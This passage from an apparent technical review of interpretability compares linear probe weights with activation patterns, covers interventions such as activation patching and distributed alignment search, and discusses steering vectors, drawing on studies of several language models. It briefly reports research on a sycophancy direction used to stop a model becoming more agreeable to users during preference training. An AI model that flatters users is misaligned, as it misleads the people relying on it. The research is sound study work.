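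Statisticians call h₂ a suppressor variable, a predictor that helps because it is correlated with the noise in another predictor. For example, a written test of mechanical skill partly measures reading ability. A regression that predicts who will be a good mechanic might therefore give a reading test a negative weight, even if reading ability makes no difference to the job.

Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter. It has to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight doesn't show which it is doing. In one of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's average differs between the classes. Within each class, the channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first. It helps cancel the noise in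 the first channel, which raises accuracy from about 93% to 99%.

More data would only make these weights more certain. A lasso penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels.

### From weights to pattern

The conversion reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, it predicts each entry of the activation from the probe's score, z = w·h. The slope for entry j is Cov(hⱼ, z)/Var(z). Since z is a weighted sum of the entries, Cov(hⱼ, z) is the j-th entry of Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The full set of slopes is therefore

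a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

The denominator affects only the pattern's length, so the pattern points in the same direction as the covariance matrix times the weights. Haufe and colleagues prove that if centred h is written as az plus a remainder, a is the only vector that makes the remainder uncorrelated with the score z.

In the example with two entries, h₁ has variance 5, h₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives the pattern (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first entry varies with truth.

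For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix S, the link to the mean difference takes a few lines. The density of a class with average μ is proportional to exp(−½(h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ)). The best classifier compares the logarithms of the two densities. The term hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for both classes and cancels, which leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹h + constant.

The best weights are therefore w = S⁻¹Δ, where S is the within-class covariance and Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean difference. Multiplying w by S gives back Δ. Multiplying w by Σ, the covariance of all the activations, gives the same direction. If a share p of the examples are in class 1, then Σ = S + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, and the extra term only adds a multiple of Δ.

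Least squares gives the same result without assuming normal distributions. Its weights are Σ⁻¹c, where c is the covariance of each entry with the label, so the pattern is proportional to c. For a true/false label, c is proportional to Δ. A researcher can therefore get the pattern by subtracting two averages, without fitting a probe. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used the mean difference itself as a classifier, which they called a "mass-mean probe".

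With a ridge penalty α, the pattern becomes Σ(Σ + αI)⁻¹Δ. As α grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the mean difference Δ, so converting them to a pattern makes the description worse by multiplying Δ by Σ. In the example with two entries, a very strong penalty gives weights proportional to (1, 0), which are already the right description, but the pattern is proportional to (5, 4), which assigns a strong signal to the empty entry. Computing the mean difference directly is safer than converting the weights of a heavily penalised probe.

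Removing the filter from the activations also has a different effect from removing the pattern. If we project out the weight direction (1, −1), what remains is proportional to h₁ + h₂ = s + 2d, which still classifies about 60% of statements correctly. If we project out the pattern (1, 0), only h₂ remains, which has no information about truth. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prove more generally that, among single directions, removing the pattern eliminates all linearly readable information about the property, while removing the filter usually leaves some that a newly fitted probe can find.

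They also point out that a sparse autoencoder has both filters and patterns. The encoder's weights are filters because they are used to compute how active a feature is. The decoder's vectors are patterns because they are used to add the feature back into the activation. Someone who wants to describe where a feature lies in the activations should use the decoder.

### How often does this happen in real data?

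Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each and compared the fitted vectors with the true pattern of the signal.

| Logistic probe | Correlation of weights with true pattern |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
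| Lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.76 |

The patterns computed from the same probes had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the probes put large weights on the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. Those weights were so stable across datasets that they would have been significantly different from zero in a statistical test.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that such examples combine weak signals with strong noise. They divided five minutes of resting-state recordings, from 38 usable electrode channels in one epilepsy patient's brain, into 116 trials of two made-up conditions. They added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, varying its strength and the number of channels that received it. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by weight.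 When the signal was weak, channels without it also got weight, but they seldom ranked among the top ten. Testing each channel separately, which is close to reading the pattern, also produced some false positives.

This is decent evidence that the worst case isn't the usual one in such recordings, but the top-ten measure is lenient. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that in real recordings, typically 2% to 20% of channels respond to a condition, which is at most about eight of 38. If a classifier gives every channel some weight, its top ten would therefore include at least two channels that don't respond. They also acknowledge that they kept the patient's own noise correlations throughout, and suppressor weights depend on those correlations. They conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it's hard to know whether they can be in a particular dataset.

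In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) recommend interpreting a decoder's accuracy instead of its weights. Accuracy on new data can show that a brain region contains some information in a format that a linear readout could use. How much it shows depends on how the new data differ from the training data. Even in the retina, a decoder trained to distinguish one cat photo from one dog photo would work on new recordings of responses to the same two photos. Only a test with photos of other cats and dogs can show that a region separates the two categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that calling information a "representation" requires evidence that other regions read it.

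*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measures how different the two vectors are for 150 of its probes for patching success, covering 25 tasks and three layers each of the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Median cosine similarity | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
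| Weights, least similar pair of folds | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of folds | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference, least similar pair of folds | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so these weight vectors are a poor guide to how the activations differ between success and failure. The noise correlations that Haufe and colleagues warned about matter here.

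The last three rows compare five versions of each probe, each trained without one fifth of the questions. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, which raises all the cosines. Even if a mean difference were pure noise, two versions would have a cosine of about 0.75. By the same arithmetic, the mean difference's 0.99 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96 between entirely separate samples, while the weight vectors' cosine would correspond to only about 0.3. The 0.3 is rough and pessimistic, since weights aren't simple averages and the table uses the least similar of ten pairs, but the mean difference is clearly the more stable vector.

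### What else varies with the label

A stable pattern can still be misleading about which features have an effect. In the running example, two features have correlation 0.99 and true weights (1, 0). Multiplying the correlation matrix by these weights gives a pattern of (1, 0.99). With 100 examples, sampling noise would typically change the pattern's direction by less than half a degree. But the pattern makes x₂ look almost as important as x₁, even though x₂ has no effect.

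The pattern also includes confounds, which are other properties that vary with the label. Suppose the first entry of an activation is truth plus noise with variance 0.1, and the second is 5 times sentence length plus the same amount of noise. Truth and length are both standardised and have a correlation of 0.3 in this dataset. The covariances with truth are then 1 for the first entry and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for the second. The pattern is therefore (1, 1.5), which points more towards length than towards truth. Least squares gives weights of about (0.90, 0.01), so the length entry gets almost no weight.

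| Example | Weights | Pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries share noise | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | Only the first entry encodes truth |
| Running example | (1, 0) | (1, 0.99) | Only x₁ affects the target |
| Confound with large variance | (0.90, 0.01) | (1, 1.5) | Only the first entry encodes truth |

Haufe and colleagues describe this last problem in brain recordings. A large artefact that is only slightly correlated with the task can dominate the pattern, even when a weaker brain signal is closely tied to the task. They suggest looking at correlations instead of covariances in such cases. In the example, the correlations with truth are 0.95 and 0.30, which puts the entries in the right order. But correlations depend on the choice of axes, so this helps less with residual-stream coordinates.

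Whether to read the weights or the pattern depends partly on what causes what. In the running example, the features produce the target, so the regression weights describe the process. When a network reads a statement, the text produces the activation, so a claim about how the network encodes truth is a claim about how activations change with truth. The pattern is the better vector for that claim, provided nothing else changes along with truth. A probe that predicts the model's own answer is different, because the activations help produce that answer. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same exception for decoders that predict a person's behaviour from brain activity, which they accept as rough models of the brain's computation.

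The pattern doesn't show whether the network uses the information, because it includes every part of the activation that varies with the label. A layer that does use the information has to separate it from the same noise as a probe would, so the layer's weights may resemble a filter more than the pattern. In the example where two entries share noise, a layer needs weights near (1, −1) to compute truth accurately, while the pattern is (1, 0).

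The mean differences in the chain-of-thought study are probably confounded by position, since earlier activations succeed more often and the study controls for position only when measuring the probes' accuracy. The cosine of 0.99 between folds could partly reflect an effect of position that is the same in every fold.

### Removing the confounds

Researchers can remove many confounds by collecting matched examples. Fel and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their training set, every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. To find the background direction, they put each of 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the differences in activation. The bird is the same in both images, so its species can't contribute to the direction.

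They then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the background direction, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalising the mean difference gave over 95% accuracy when the image network was frozen and only a linear classifier on top was trained.

To compare this with other directions, they used a family that runs from the filter to the pattern and beyond. For a direction v of length one, let R² be the squared correlation between v·h and the label, and V the variance of v·h. The family maximises

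R² × V^γ.

With γ = 0, variance doesn't matter and the result is the least-squares probe. With γ = 1 and classes of equal size, the product equals (v·Δ)²/4, which is largest when v points along the mean difference Δ. As γ grows further, v approaches the first principal component, regardless of the label.

Penalising the least-squares direction worked worst, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and then fell. This fits the theory that only weights perpendicular to the pattern ignore the property altogether. A classifier with weights (1, 1) is perpendicular to the filter (1, −1), so it satisfies a penalty on the filter, but it still responds to the first entry. The mean difference wasn't always the best direction to penalise, though, since the nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 points more accurate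 with γ near 1.5.

Matching is harder for text. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" differ in country as well as truth, so a researcher has to average over many pairs in which each country appears in both true and false statements. Averaging can't remove some confounds. For example, if all the sentences are affirmative, the mean difference will still include a signal that correlates with truth in those sentences but reverses under negation.

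Another option is to regress the activations on several labels at once. In the example with sentence length, regressing each entry on both truth and length would recover the vector (1, 0) for truth and (0, 5) for length. But Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that when the labels are correlated, these coefficients are as hard to interpret as a decoder's. The problem is small at a correlation of 0.3, where the variance inflation factor is only 1.1, but a correlation of 0.99 would bring back the instability that the pattern was supposed to avoid. The regression also can't adjust for an unlabelled confound.

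### Reading a mean difference through its examples

A vector of 4,096 numbers becomes an explanation only when someone interprets it, commonly by looking at the tokens whose activations score highest along it. Fel and colleagues tried this with a mean difference for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The direction separated sycophantic replies from others with an AUROC of 0.981, and penalising reliance on it kept OLMo-3-7B from becoming more sycophantic during preference training. Yet when a language model labelled the direction's highest-scoring tokens, most of the labels described formatting, boilerplate or the boundaries of sequences. Labels about agreement appeared only in the first eight layers, where the direction responded to the opening words of the replies used to compute it.

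The top-scoring tokens may look odd because formatting confounds the mean difference, or because scoring tokens uses the pattern as if it were a filter. In the example with two entries, scoring with the pattern (1, 0) gives s + d, where d is noise with four times the variance of s. The highest-scoring activations would then mostly be those with large noise, even though the pattern is exactly right. So odd top tokens don't prove that a mean difference is wrong, but they don't support the name given to it either. Scoring the tokens with a filter for the same property, such as a well-fitted probe, would help separate the two explanations.

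Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, while keeping the probe's performance on the task. It isn't surprising that such a sum exists, because a mean difference is already a weighted sum of all the training activations, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, and so is a least-squares probe fitted by gradient descent from zero. Their method shows that ten activations can be enough, which is few enough for a person to read the corresponding texts.

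Unlike ordinary weight vectors, their probes are also invariant to affine transformations of the activations, which include any combination of rotating, stretching and shifting them. Leask and Al Moubayed found that such transformations partly explain why a probe trained on a base model sometimes does badly on its fine-tuned version. Comparing weight vectors directly can therefore exaggerate how much fine-tuning has changed the model's representations.

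The ten examples could still be somewhat arbitrary. If many sets of ten perform equally well, the texts a researcher reads may depend on the selection method, as a lasso can select different neurons from one resample to the next. Repeating the decomposition on new samples would show whether the same kinds of text keep appearing. The sum also only has to preserve task performance, so it can reproduce a filter as easily as a pattern, and some of the ten texts may only cancel noise.

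## Do the weights show what the network uses?

Neither a probe's weights nor its activation pattern can show on its own that the network uses a direction. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along that direction while the network runs and compare the new output with the output they predicted.

### How interventions work

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a base prompt names someone born in the 1920s and a source prompt names someone born in the 1980s, with activations h_b and h_s at the same layer. For a direction v of length one, the intervention replaces h_b with

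h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

The new activation has the source's value along v and the base's values along every perpendicular direction. If later layers read the birth year from v, the predicted decade should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s. A researcher can also copy the source's whole activation, which shows how much the output depends on that point in the network.

Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. Zero-ablation sets a neuron, an SAE feature or the component along v to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. If the network does worse afterwards, it probably used that part. A small drop in performance is harder to interpret because later layers sometimes compensate.

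Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction from the results of interventions. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Earlier methods had to try out possible locations by brute force, and they assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons. DAS works like this:

1. Write down a simple model of the task, and use it to work out what the network should output after each swap.
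2. Start from a random direction, or from a random rotation of the activation space if the variable needs several dimensions.
3. Run the interchange on many pairs of prompts and measure how far the outputs are from the predicted ones.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat from step 3.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. In a small network trained on a logical equality task, DAS reached 100%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and changed the method so that it learns how many dimensions to swap.

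A probe is fit only to the labels, while DAS is fit only to the network's output. If the two find similar directions, that is a good sign that the network uses the probe's direction.

### Probes that predict well and change nothing

Emneby and colleagues made this comparison on the two networks mentioned earlier, a small transformer and Llama-2-7B.

The small transformer has four layers and 64-dimensional activations. Its training sequences came from a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly among three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The symbols don't fully reveal the current state, so predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief state. Emneby and colleagues could calculate the exact belief for every sequence and the correct prediction for every belief,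 so they knew what the output should be after any intervention.

They fitted probes to the three belief probabilities and used each probe to steer the network. To change the belief by a chosen amount, they made the smallest change to the activation that would change the probe's reading by that amount. They started near each of the three beliefs that are fully certain, steered towards 496 evenly spaced targets, and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones.

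For Llama-2-7B, the prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. The intervention swapped one direction at layer 8, on the last token of the name. The intervention error is the squared difference between the source person's true decade and the average decade under the model's digit probabilities after the swap.

| Network | Direction | Probe error in sample | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
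|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

(For DAS, the probe error is that of a linear readout fitted afterwards to the learned direction. In the small transformer, each method finds a plane, and the angle is the larger of the two principal angles.)

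The least-squares probes had the lowest probe error on both networks, but changes along their directions barely altered the output. On Llama, the least-squares probe's intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. This corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades, compared with 2.7 for the ridge probe and 2.5 for DAS.

The low variance of the least-squares directions explains much of this. Two people's activations typically differ by about √(2 × variance) along a direction. That is about 0.2 for the least-squares probe on Llama and 2.8 for the ridge probe, so swapping along the least-squares direction changes the activation much less. Steering the small transformer is similar. The least-squares probe there has very large weights, so a tiny change in the activation shifts the probe's output but has little effect on the rest of the network. The test was still worth doing because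 later layers could amplify such a small signal.

Emneby and colleagues also swapped each principal component separately. The least-squares probes had most of their squared weight on components with almost no effect, while the ridge probes had most of theirs on components with a strong effect. Components with little effect individually might still matter together, so they ran DAS within the span of the 100 components to which Llama's least-squares probe gave the most weight. DAS found no direction with an effect, but those components have only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so this test leaves out most of the weight vector. In the small transformer, seven components had over 99.9% of the squared weight, and DAS found no direction with an effect in their span either.

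### Why held-out accuracy caught only one of the failures

On Llama, as described earlier, a held-out test showed that the least-squares probe did worse than ridge on new prompts. On the small transformer, the same kind of 80/20 split gave the opposite ranking, with a held-out error of 0.0004 for the least-squares probe and 0.005 for the ridge probe. A researcher choosing by held-out error would therefore have picked the least-squares probe, which was inert.

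A held-out test only penalises a probe for relying on relations that don't recur in new data. Much of the weight in Llama's probe came from chance covariances that disappeared in other prompts. The small transformer has only 64 dimensions, and the dataset contains all 9,840 possible sequences of up to eight symbols, so there is little sampling noise to fit. The faint covariance between a nearly constant direction and the belief state is real and recurs in the held-out sequences, but the network doesn't use it.

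### Choosing the penalty by intervention

Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting ridge probes over a range of penalties, intervening with each probe, and keeping the penalty with the lowest intervention error. As the penalty grows, the probe's in-sample error only rises, while the intervention error falls and then rises again.

On Llama, the ridge probe's direction turned steadily from the least-squares direction towards the DAS direction as the penalty grew, then away from it once the penalty was too strong. Under a very strong penalty, a probe's direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the target, which has the same direction as the activation pattern. So on this task, the activation pattern seems to be a worse guide to what the network uses than a moderately penalised probe. In the small transformer, the angle between the probe and DAS directions didn't increase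 again at high penalties.

The agreement with DAS is fairly strong evidence. The interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen ridge probes, each fitted to labels alone. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within two degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26 degrees isn't a coincidence. Ridge also isn't just following variance, since the probe largely ignores Llama's top principal component, which has about 6,700 times the variance of the chosen direction.

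The evidence is limited to regression on continuous targets, in both the theory and the experiments, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers. The experiments included only one language model, tested on one property at the layer where interventions worked best. Even DAS gave only partial control, removing about half of the squared error on Llama. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because it is measured against people's true birth years and the model presumably hasn't learned all of them.

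The method also requires knowing the correct output for every intervention. This is easy for birth decades but harder for a property such as truth, where it may be unclear how the model's next word should change.

### What observations leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a better statistic computed from the same activations and outputs would not, in general, make the intervention unnecessary.

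Their argument works with just two prompts. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the outputs are 0 and 1. The network might compute

F(x) = (x₁ − 1)/2 or F(x) = (x₁ − 1)/2 + 10(x₂ − 2).

Both functions give the observed outputs, because x₂ is 2 in both prompts. But if we add 0.1 to x₂, the first function's output stays the same and the second's rises by 1. Replacing the 10 with any other number gives another function that fits, so x₂ could have any effect on the output and still fit the observations. Every correlation, mean difference and probe coefficient is the same under all these functions, so we can't use them to work out which function is right.

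The same holds with more prompts whenever the average edit moves the activation outside the span of the differences between observed activations. When there are more dimensions than examples, a probe's weights are arbitrary in the directions outside this span. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, with at most eleven prompts per group. The differences between activations in such a group span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit fell outside them. The theorem is a weaker objection to a probe trained on many thousands of varied prompts, because the differences between their activations may span the whole space.

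A researcher who has the network's weights can calculate what the observations do not determine. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient of the output, which describes its rate of change along every direction. Multiplying the gradient by the edit and averaging over prompts gives the edit's first-order effect, which Guo and colleagues call its attribution.

### Three sources of error

A probe also implies a prediction about an intervention, namely its coefficient times the average change in its reading. Guo and colleagues prove that this prediction differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

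implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The Stein residual arises when the network's response is curved. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often, and the output is its cube. A linear probe fitted to these two points has a slope of 1. But the derivative, 3x², equals 3 at both points, so a small change in the activation has three times the effect that the probe implies.

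The omitted-variable term arises when the edit changes one variable without changing others that normally vary with it. Suppose the two entries of an activation are always identical, so that h = (X, X), and the network uses only the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly with a coefficient of 1, which implies that raising this entry by 1 raises the output by 1, but the actual effect is zero. Natural prompts can't reveal the error because they never change one entry without the other. Dropping x₁ from the running example leads to nearly the same mistake.

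The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. Suppose an activation x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is x²/4. Setting x to zero is an edit of 0 where x is 0 and −2 where x is 2. The regression slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the probe implies an average change of −0.5 in the output. The gradient, x/2, is 0 where x is 0 and 1 where x is 2, so the network is most sensitive where the edit is largest. Multiplying the edit by the gradient on each prompt and averaging gives an attribution of −1.

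In this last example, though, the probe is right about the actual ablation. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and doesn't change on the others, an average change of −0.5. The gradient overstates the effect because it describes only small changes, and the response flattens out on the way to zero. Attributions should therefore also be checked against real interventions.

### How large the gap is in language models

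Guo and colleagues ran those checks on GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, completing patterns and doing simple arithmetic. For each SAE feature, a probe predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from the final token's activation along that feature's direction. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 to measure effects.

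| Model | Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient | Ablations with correct sign, gradient | Ablations with correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The attributions were close to the real effects of small steering edits, with a median ratio of 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. Guo and colleagues measured this on a separate set of features, chosen for their large probe coefficients, where the real effects were even smaller, with a median below 1% of the coefficient. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each roughly half the size of the coefficient or larger. That makes sense for probes that use one feature at a time, since each coefficient also includes the effects of whatever varies with that feature. A joint regression on all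 the features would omit less, but collinearity would make its weights unstable again.

The probes' scores of 17% to 35% aren't comparable to the 50% expected from coin flips, because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. A probe on the final token implies no change when the ablated feature is active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe implied practically no change for about a third of the features, even though the attribution was not negligible. The figures for Llama are less certain because the selection produced only 23 feature-task pairs.

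One of the prompts was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. An importance test based on activations and outputs ranked 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates the problem.

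Gradients also predict the effects of edits only up to a certain size. They remained accurate for steering edits as large as a feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that size, the actual effect differed from the attribution by more than half for most features.

### When interventions mislead

Intervening can also mislead, because it can put the network in a state that no input would produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a direction can then appear to carry a variable that the network carries elsewhere.

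Their smallest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x, and only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

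The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant units. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, an interchange along v changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input even though the unit that normally carries the signal hasn't changed, because the interchange uses the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

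Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, with "Mary" as the right answer. They used DAS to look for a direction encoding the order of the names, and measured how much a swap along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. In a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to matter little for this task, swapping along this direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, while swapping the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the residual stream only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they considered that direction faithful to the model's computation.

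Emneby and colleagues argue that their swaps limit this risk because they copy values that the source activation really has. That isn't enough on its own, because the value copied along v in the three-unit network also comes from the source, and the resulting combination is still unnatural. Their ridge result guards against the risk better, because a ridge probe gives almost no weight to a dormant direction, which hardly varies across natural inputs. The ridge probe moved Llama's predicted decade nearly as well as DAS did, and it could hardly have done so through a dormant direction.

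### Is "illusion" the right word?

Several of the researchers behind DAS rejected the criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of swaps, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task, so one of them can matter without being able to change the answer alone.

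Wu and colleagues also applied the test for illusions to the third hidden unit, the one that carries the signal. After removing the part of this direction that the output ignores, they got an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

The interchange formula requires a direction of length one, but their calculation doesn't rescale the remaining part to that length. They say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss entirely and returns the output to 5. The same is true of the illusory direction, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output. The three-unit network is therefore too small for the test to distinguish anything. The test is more informative in the feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, where up to 768 dimensions affect the output.

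The small network does support another point in the reply, that an unnatural activation doesn't by itself make an intervention misleading. Swapping only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found unnatural activations after three common kinds of intervention (mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and DAS). They call the departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't use. Which label applies depends partly on the claim, because the pathway matters to anyone explaining how the network normally works but may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

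### How often do interventions use hidden pathways?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers could detect pernicious cases. Each pathway stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed a later layer beyond its normal range. By switching the pathways off, they could see which successful interventions had depended on them.

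DAS often used the planted pathways. In one task, the models chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen trained DAS with the more conspicuous kinds of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task relied mainly on those pathways. For subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

On the pronoun task, measuring how far the changed activation lay from natural ones failed to identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. Two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, where chance is 0.5, so the activations in these successes were typically closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes.

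Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This check had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for the conspicuous pathways, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

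In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the main directions carrying the signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious. These results suggest that ordinary interventions rarely rely on pathways that push single neurons out of range, but they don't rule out pathways in which only the combination of neuron values is unnatural. The same check detected 80% to 94% of planted cases of the first kind and at most 2.6% of the second.

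### Effects larger than the whole activation's

A learned direction can also exaggerate an effect without any separate hidden pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked why swapping one DAS direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does.

Suppose the source and base activations differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output's gradient is g = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation changes the output by g·Δ = 1. Swapping along a unit direction d changes it by (g·d)(d·Δ), which is largest, at 1.21, when d points halfway between Δ and g. That swap also moves the second entry by 0.35, although the two activations have the same second entry. The extra 0.21 is therefore an effect that the network doesn't produce when it processes the source input.

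The usual training objective for DAS rewards such directions, because it keeps improving as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last activation before the output in fourteen models. Copying this whole activation must have the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with the usual objective had a median effect of 1.6 to 3.0 times that, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the effect of DAS was typically within about 3% of that target.

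They also tested 18,221 combinations of task, layer and text region in six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation in 16,489 of them. In 4,300 cases, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small.

This makes DAS a less neutral standard for judging probes. Emneby and colleagues trained it to match the source's decade, which rewards overshooting less than the usual objective does. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that even directions trained toward a fixed target tend to have a larger effect than the whole activation inside a network if the target is the effect of replacing the entire input. So some of the 26-degree angle between the ridge probe and DAS on Llama could come from DAS moving away from the direction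 the network uses. Copying the whole layer-8 activation would show how much of the remaining error any single direction could be expected to remove.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting this comparison next to every learned effect. The comparison wouldn't catch every illusion, because it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction changes the output from 1 to 5, as does copying the whole hidden layer.

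## If a steering vector works, is it the direction the network uses?

Steering is a causal test that takes less compute than DAS. If pushing activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, Barez and colleagues take this as evidence that the corresponding representation influences the behaviour. But very different vectors can produce the same change, so a successful test doesn't show that the network uses the direction tested.

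### Vectors that later layers ignore

In 2026, two researchers argued that a network's behaviour alone isn't enough to identify a steering vector. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the outputs by about Jv, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian. J has one row per output and one column per entry of the activation, and each number in it is the rate at which the row's output changes as the column's entry rises. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v + n and v have the same effect to first order. The vectors n for which Jn = 0 form the null space of J.

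Suppose an activation has three entries, the network has two outputs, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Adding n = (1, 1, −1) to the activation changes neither output. Steering with v = (2, 0, 0) raises the first output by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Steering with v − 2n = (0, −2, 2) has the same effect, even though this vector is perpendicular to v.

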